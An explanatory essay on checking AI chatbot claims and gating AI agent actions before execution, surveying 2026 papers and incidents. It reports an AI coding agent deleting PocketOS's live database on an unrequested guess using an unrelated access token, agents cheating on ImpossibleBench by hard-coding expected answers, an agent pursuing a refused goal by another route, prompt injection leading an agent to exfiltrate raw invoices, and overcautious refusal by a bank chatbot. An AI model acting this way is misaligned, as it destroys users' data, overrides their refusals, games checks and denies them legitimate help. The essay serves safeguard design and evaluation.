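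A certificate has to concern the case at hand, so a committee report about a different lease would not count. Romanchuk's rules get this case wrong. The answer is also "Undetermined" if there are adequate certificates for both yes and no, a case that Hintsanen's gate gets wrong.

Denying a claim can take more evidence than asserting it. The system can assert that a corrupt deal took place once it has documented one, but to deny it, the system must rule out every deal that would count, and a failed search doesn't do that. Similarly, one email from the audit team shows that somebody needs vol-7, but "nobody needs vol-7" is a claim about everyone in the company, and the access records don't support it. The company could make that claim provable by declaring that a volume's registered owner decides whether it is needed, so that a signed note from the owner would be enough.

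Jülich also proves that a system can answer every question in its scope with a definite yes or no, and back each answer with a valid certificate, only if there is a procedure that decides all those questions. Running the system and reading its certificates would itself be such a procedure. Where none exists, the designer has to issue some verdicts without certificates, treat a lack of proof as a denial, exclude the hard cases, or allow "Undetermined".

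For anyone comparing systems, the proof implies that a fall in the number of "Undetermined" answers might mean either that a company has obtained better records or that it has moved the difficult questions out of scope.

The hardest objection to answer is that a gate can't require a certificate for a claim it hasn't recognised. A chatbot replies in ordinary prose, which may contain a dozen claims or only imply one. Jülich concedes that the paper doesn't solve the problem of identifying claims in open-ended text. If the software can't match a sentence to a defined claim, it returns "Undetermined". Blocking every such sentence would block most conversation, while a looser rule would let implied claims through.

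Related work suggests that checking statements is difficult even in a restricted setting. In *Knowledization*, Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a system that marks claims as certified, rejected or unresolved, and tested part of it on simulated scenes. Its lists of up to 32 candidate claims had an average recall of 66.4%, but it linked claims to exactly the right objects and evidence only 17.3% of the time. The claims were about sensor data, not conversations, and Jiao and colleagues don't present the results as evidence that the system works in deployment.

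For the short term, Jülich recommends templates and forms that fix in advance which claim the system is making. That could work well for the storage agent, which needs perhaps five kinds of statement about a volume, but it would work much less well for a general chatbot.

Certificates also shift trust to the chatbot's sources without removing the need for it. If the congressional committee were corrupt, its finding could still meet the declared standard, and the chatbot would repeat it with a certificate attached. The certificate would at least identify the committee as the source, so people could challenge it.

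### The price of abstaining

Blocking an answer can also do harm. freeCodeCamp describes a customer who asked the chatbot of the British bank Virgin Money to merge two savings accounts. The chatbot objected to the customer's language and threatened to end the conversation, apparently because the customer had used the word "virgin". Like Romanchuk's rules, the filter reacted to a word regardless of its meaning.

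In Hintsanen's 50-question test, the instruction to abstain made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each withhold an answer to one of the ten answerable questions. This loss would matter more at a help desk, where most questions are answerable. Suppose a help desk gets 1,000 questions and its documents answer 950. Without the instruction, GPT-4o-mini answered 19 of the 40 test questions on which it should have abstained. At that rate, it would give about 24 unjustified answers to the help desk's 50 unanswerable questions. The instruction would prevent all of them, but if the model still withheld one in ten good answers, it would withhold 95. The instruction would be worthwhile only if an unjustified answer did at least four times as much harm as a good answer does good.

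On the same figures, the gate alone would prevent about 11 of the 24 unjustified answers and withhold no good ones. A help desk might reasonably prefer it despite its poor overall score, but ten answerable questions are far too few to decide whether it should. A gate that withheld a quarter of all good answers would still have about a 6% chance of withholding none in ten.

Hintsanen suggests letting the gate override the model's refusal when S is very low. This could recover some good answers, but S is also low when a model consistently repeats one of two conflicting sources, so some of those errors would return.

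Newer models lose correct answers to such checks too. When Kalai and colleagues tried an abstention check on four leading models of 2025, it removed about a quarter of Grok 4's correct answers and a somewhat smaller share of the other three models'. But the questions were difficult and the models often got them wrong, so a help desk with good documents should lose a smaller share.

It is often better to release a weaker statement. A gate could return "vol-7 is unused" to the model with the reason for blocking it, then accept "vol-7 has had no reads since April, and I don't know whether anyone needs it." The user would still get almost all the information the agent had. Jülich's chatbot similarly lists which conditions for corruption are established. But Jülich warns that a hedged statement can still act as a verdict. Many readers would take "it is likely that the secretary was corrupt" as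 an accusation.

Even "Undetermined" can have that effect. If a chatbot gives that answer about a named person for months, people may suspect wrongdoing, although the system may be abstaining only because it is hard to rule out every possible deal. Jülich proposes also asking about specific allegations, because the system can refute a named payment much more easily. Abstentions may also be more common for groups with poor official records, which would then face more delays, so Jülich wants institutions to track the abstention rate for each group.

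Somebody has to decide what happens after an abstention. If the storage agent abstains on whether anyone needs vol-7, the company pays for the volume a little longer while someone asks the audit team. A benefits office that gets "Undetermined" about a claim may have a legal deadline, and the claimant may be unable to pay the rent until the office decides. The office needs a rule for these cases before the deadline arrives, such as paying provisionally or passing the claim to a caseworker.

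## Checking actions before they are executed

According to the AI Incident Database, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS on 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the sequence in a public post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a `volumeDelete` command with the volume's ID. Nine seconds later, the database and the backups that Railway kept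 in the same volume were gone.

When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. An explanation written afterwards may not give the real cause, but nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and Crane reports no sign that it checked what the volume held.

Railway's software checked that the token was valid, then ran the command to delete the volume without checking whether it was in use or requiring a person to confirm. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that deletions made through the company's website could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletions made through its API took effect immediately.

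The token was also far too powerful. Crane had created it to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete volumes. He wrote that Railway had no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but concedes that the setup process didn't make it obvious which one to pick.

Railway restored PocketOS's data within 30 minutes of reaching its founder, as Railway's chief executive confirms in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway had separate disaster backups. On 1 May, it announced that volumes deleted through the programming interface would also stay recoverable for 48 hours (Railway, 2026).

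Much of the evidence on containing coding agents consists of incident reports and accounts from single organisations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found evidence of this kind, but no controlled comparison of the practices it recommends.

### Propose, check, execute

Most proposals for preventing such accidents follow the same sequence. The model writes a structured description of an action, and software outside the model checks it against a policy and the actual state of the system. If the action passes, the software carries it out using credentials that the model never receives.

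He and Yu (2026) worked this out in detail for cloud infrastructure in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*. Their model receives a view of the system in which labels such as "Node-A7x" replace real names and addresses. It returns a proposal with an action, a target, parameters and a justification. The storage agent might propose the action "delete" for the target "Volume-B3", with no parameters and the justification "no reads since April".

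A function E then returns 1 to approve the proposal or 0 to reject it:

E(*i*, *s*, P) = E_policy(*i*, *s*, P) ∧ E_consistency(*i*, J, *ŝ*).

Here *i* is the proposal, *s* the true state of the system, P the set of policies, J the justification and *ŝ* the disguised state; ∧ means both checks must return 1. The policy check applies written rules, such as limits on destroying production resources. The consistency check compares the justification with current measurements. If the model proposes shutting down a machine because of "high CPU utilization" but the machine is running at 15%, the proposal fails this check. When a check can't finish, the system rejects the proposal.

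He and Yu prove that every executed action has passed this evaluation, given four assumptions:

1. The evaluation always gives the same decision for the same input.
2. An approved proposal always translates into the same action.
3. Every change to the system goes through this one path.
4. The context contains everything needed to judge whether the proposal is correct and safe.

The third assumption did not hold in the PocketOS case, because a token stored in a file gave the agent a second way to act. The fourth assumes away most of the difficulty with vol-7, since there may be no database that records whether the audit team still needs the files.

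The prototype checked 10,000 proposals for a simulated cloud, 7,500 of them routine and 2,500 unsafe. The policy check stopped 2,325 of the unsafe ones (93%), and the consistency check stopped the other 175 (7%). All the routine proposals ran. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds, and 95% of proposals took no more than 21.7. Checking 300 tool calls would add about four seconds, so this kind of check avoids the heavy overhead of consulting another model at every step.

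The perfect score is less impressive because He and Yu built the benchmark themselves. Every unsafe proposal in it either broke a written rule or contradicted a measurement, which are the two faults the checks are designed to detect. A proposal to delete vol-7 on a guess could pass both checks. It passes the policy check if the rules let the agent delete idle volumes, and it passes the consistency check because "no reads since April" is true.

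Checks against actual state work in commercial use. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (Ashkenazi, Kloz and Ulianchenko, 2026) describes a gate used in the customer-care assistant at Wix, a company that hosts websites. The assistant has ten procedures for web domains, each of which stops under certain conditions. For instance, connecting a domain fails if the customer is on a free plan. The gate tests these conditions first and hides any procedure that would fail. Over about a month, it removed 59.4% of the possible pairings between a relevant message and a procedure. In a replay of 1,000 conversations chosen because the gate had mattered in them, the model without the gate picked an impossible procedure in 78. Ashkenazi and colleagues point out that passing the gate shows only that no known obstacle exists; the customer may not want the procedure.

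### What the Command Gate guarantees

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) states the general guarantee as a theorem about a "Command Gate". The gate uses a finite list of action types and a rule that takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the rule is deterministic and isn't a language model, and every action has to pass through it, then nothing the model writes can cause the system to execute an action that is missing from the list or that the rule denies.

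This follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it is still useful because none of them is about the model. A web page with hidden instructions might persuade a model to propose emailing a password file to a stranger, and training can't rule that out with certainty. Persuasion has no effect on the gate, so if σ denies the email, it isn't sent.

The theorem doesn't ensure that a permitted action is wise. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish overall safety from authorisation security, which means that forbidden actions don't run. Someone with permission to send emails can still send a harmful one.

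The storage agent has permission to delete volumes because the company asked it to cut storage costs. The check σ therefore returns "allow" for vol-7 whether the agent has found a signed note from the owner or only that the volume isn't being read.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. Three developers had turned off approval prompts because the prompts interrupted their work. Two of their agents then deleted scratch tables from production databases. The developers had just created these tables and meant to rebuild them, so the deletions were authorised and did no harm. But the controls could not have distinguished a scratch table from a critical one.

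A company can narrow the gap by writing the required evidence into the rule. For example, σ could deny any deletion unless the owner has released the volume. The theorem would then guarantee that the agent never deletes a volume without a release, however sure it sounds. For this to work, σ has to read the release from a record that the agent can't edit. If σ relied on an "owner has released" field in the agent's proposal, it could approve a deletion based on the agent's guess. Somebody also has to think of such a rule before an accident happens, for every kind of action that can cause serious harm.

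### Keeping guesses out of the record

Three other designs check the agent's reasons for acting more directly. *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the ReAct loop among three models. The Brain reasons and proposes a command, which runs only if the Critic accepts it with a confidence of at least 0.7. After each command, the Context Manager rewrites a short record called STATE, which should contain only facts that the results support, and leaves out the Brain's unverified reasoning. The agent can't finish until the Context Manager finds enough support in STATE for the final answer.

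In the storage example, STATE would contain "vol-7 has had no reads since April" but not "vol-7 is unused". The Critic would receive a delete command alongside a record that lists no owner. This comes close to checking whether the command is warranted. However, the Critic enforces only configured constraints and doesn't judge whether a command is a good idea, so someone would still have to add a constraint that deletion requires a release from the owner.

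The researchers tested the design on GAIA, a set of questions that require research with tools, and on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, with the change from plain ReAct in brackets:

| Brain | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 41.4% (+6.5) | 44.0% (+7.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5% (+4.2) | 54.1% (+5.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.6% (+1.0) | 65.6% (−0.3) |

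The accuracy gains were largest for the weakest model and disappeared for the strongest, so they would probably be small for current models. Even with Opus 4.5, though, the agent guessed less. A separate model read the GAIA runs and found text acknowledging a guess in 21.0% of them with ReAct and 15.1% with DeReAct. The share of runs with complete evidence rose from 61.3% to 69.7%. DeReAct cost about 2.9 times as much as ReAct on GAIA.

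The quality of STATE also depends on the model that writes it. When the small Claude Haiku 4.5 served as Context Manager for Opus 4.5 on GAIA, the judge rated STATE as good in about 80% of runs, and one such setup lowered accuracy by 5.0 points. With Opus 4.5 in both roles, the share rated good rose to between 94% and 97%. A record that software labels as verified can therefore still contain a model's mistakes. The Brain also still sees some of its earlier reasoning, so a guess can influence what it proposes. Vohra and colleagues didn't test agents whose actions have real-world side effects.

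### Sending a proposal back

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which checks an agent's proposed changes against a company's policy and returns doubtful ones to the agent with an explanation. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into code and yes-or-no questions. When the agent proposes a change, the code checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts. A second model, Kev, answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed a cancellation. Kev gives each answer a probability without writing any text, which keeps its cost below a fifth of a cent per task.

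*Think Before You Act* reports that the most important instruction to the model that writes the questions is that a condition nobody has discussed has not been ruled out. Without this instruction, a checklist for phone problems treated "the customer isn't travelling" as settled when nobody had asked. The storage agent makes the same mistake when it takes the lack of objections to deleting vol-7 as a sign that nobody needs it.

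In simulated customer service tests, JevAct raised the share of telecom tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts. The share rose for all eight models, by 16.9 percentage points on average, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. But agents fail these tasks mainly by giving up too early, and JevAct has a separate check for that, which may explain some of the gain. The gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer.

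The airline tasks are a better test of harmful actions, because the agent can book, change and cancel flights. Four of six models improved and two got worse. A small experiment with GPT-4.1, with one attempt at each of 50 tasks, shows which parts helped:

| Check before each change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, right or wrong | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
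| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72.0% |

Most of the improvement came from code that reads records. Retrying without a real check did not help GPT-4.1, but random flags helped gpt-oss-120b as much as the full gate did, so some of the apparent benefit of checking may come only from retrying.

Two features of JevAct would be dangerous for deletions. First, the gate counts an answer as "no" only if Kev assigns "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so the question of whether the owner agreed passes even at 50%. That is sensible when a wrong block does about as much harm as a wrong action, but outright deletion of vol-7 should be blocked unless Kev assigns a high probability to "yes". Second, after two revisions, the gate lets the agent's next proposal through unchecked. This prevents endless loops, and the feedback after the second flag tells the agent to talk to the customer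 instead. But an agent that kept proposing to delete vol-7 would succeed on the third try, whereas DeReAct would keep blocking it.

The questions also failed to flag 42 of the 101 changes that the researchers had labelled incorrect. The questions came from the company's policy, while the mistakes concerned what the customer had asked for.

### Comparing reasons with effects

A third approach requires the agent to state its reasons before it acts. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that runs a shell command only if the model declares what type of action it is and why it is needed. There are seven types, and three of them, such as `collect-info`, are reserved for actions that change nothing. The harness compares the files before and after the command and records any conflict with the declaration, such as when the agent declares that it is only testing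 a hypothesis but the command edits a file.

The harness was tested on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Two open-weight models completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. The harness's journal showed the cheating in 44 of those 49 runs (90%).

All 44 were detected because the agents admitted the cheating in their stated reasons. One wrote that it was replacing a formula with a table of the expected answers in order to pass the tests. The comparison with observed effects, the more original part of the design, found a contradiction in only three runs, and the stated reasons had already revealed the cheating in those. It found so few partly because most of the cheating was done through a file-editing tool. The harness assigns the type for that tool itself, so the agent made no declaration that the effects could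 contradict.

So the result depends mostly on the agents admitting what they did, and two people had to read their reasons to recognise the admissions. The experiment did not reward the models for hiding what they did, but training that penalised such admissions might. The harness also ran in a mode that records problems without blocking commands. A stricter mode refuses commands that look like edits but are labelled read-only, though effects that contradict the label can appear only after the command has run.

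The storage agent would declare a lasting change, give "remove unused volume to cut costs" as the reason, and remove the volume. The comparison would miss the mistake because it only tests whether the agent did what it declared, and nobody had established that vol-7 was unused. A person who read the reason before the removal could ask how the agent knew.

### Running the action in a copy

If nobody can tell in advance what a command will do, the harness can run it in a copy of the environment and check the result. *LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to make agents faster. A small, fast model guesses the next actions of a large, slow one, and the harness runs the guesses in a copy, leaving the real environment unchanged. The large model then chooses its own action at each step. As long as the actions match, the harness adopts the copy as the real environment without running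 them again. At the first mismatch, it discards that guess and any later ones and uses the large model's action.

With the smallest guessing model, agents finished their tasks 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast, with no systematic change in success rates. LEAP was not designed for safety, and its check can't provide any, because the large model approves exactly the actions it would have taken anyway. If it would have deleted vol-7 on a guess, it will approve the deletion.

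The mechanism would still work with a different check. The harness could delete vol-7 in the copy, run the company's programs there and adopt the copy only if none of them failed. This would reveal that a nightly job reads the volume, but not that the yearly audit does, unless someone thought to run the audit too.

Emails and payments are hard to test this way because they take effect in places the harness can't copy. A simulated mail server can accept a message, but the recipient won't read or answer it, so the trial run has to stop if the agent's next step depends on a reply. Once the real message has been sent, discarding the copy doesn't undo its effect on the recipient. A simulated bank can check the balance and the account number, but it can't show whether the seller will deliver. Reversing a real payment takes a new transaction and usually the seller's cooperation.

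Xu and colleagues tested only simulated tools on their own machines, and even there the guessing stops at each reply to the user, because the small model can't predict what the user will write next. EPISTEME avoids the problem by cutting off network access, which keeps every lasting effect where the harness can observe it but would also prevent an agent from managing cloud storage.

A harness can hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue and release them after a check. Railway's 48-hour delay does something similar for deletions: the volume is removed from use, but its data survives during the delay. Like a snapshot, the delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. PocketOS's customers noticed the next morning, when people arrived to collect rental cars whose bookings had vanished. An audit team that opens vol-7 once a year would almost certainly miss the 48-hour window.

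An agent that works in a copy also has to interrupt people less often. In *Aegis OS* (2026), the agent works in a copy and asks for approval once per batch of changes, before making them permanent. The developers replayed five of their own sessions, with 2,040 tool calls. Asking before every change would have taken 1,093 prompts, and asking once per batch took 106. Leases, which grant permission for a limited range of actions, cut this to 35.

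### Asking a person

Reducing the number of approval prompts matters because people don't review large numbers of them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, usually to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, approves whatever code is in that file.

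*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. It suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent from pursuing the same goal. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then tried another route.

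Two experiments measured how many bad requests people approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones.

Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group let more of the excessive actions through, about 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions just before an action ran. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran. A rule such as "never delete" would have blocked deletions without asking anyone, but few people set one.

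Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether showing the gate more information helps. In their leading example, a user wants to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The tool, the recipient and the filename all look fine. The request is wrong only because of what happened several steps earlier, so a gate that judges each action separately could allow it.

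Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a linked summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

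Information clearly helped people reject unsafe requests. Organising the same facts around the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

People reviewing requests at work might do worse than those in the experiment, where half of the requests were unsafe and people had a reason to stay alert. Suppose that only 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and that people are just as accurate. Moving from the short description to the best display would stop about three more unsafe requests and block about 58 more legitimate ones. The extra blocked requests would be worth accepting when the requests are to delete databases, but not when they are to edit drafts.

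Software can also use the record behind the fourth display to block actions automatically. Hossain and colleagues built software that tracks which data went into each file without relying on the agent's own account. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Blocking the violations it detected reduced the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. For violations that software can define, this looks more dependable than asking a tired person to approve actions.

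A person is most useful when they have information the software lacks. At PocketOS, a prompt showing the `volumeDelete` command would have identified the volume only by a string such as "3d2c42fb", from which a reader can't tell whether it is a test volume or the live database. Crane wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or replying by text message. An agent can type a name, so the reply needs to come through a channel the agent can't access.

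Who receives the request also matters. If the storage agent asks the programmer who started it, the programmer sees the same access records as the agent and has no better grounds for deciding. But the audit team can check whether its files are on vol-7.
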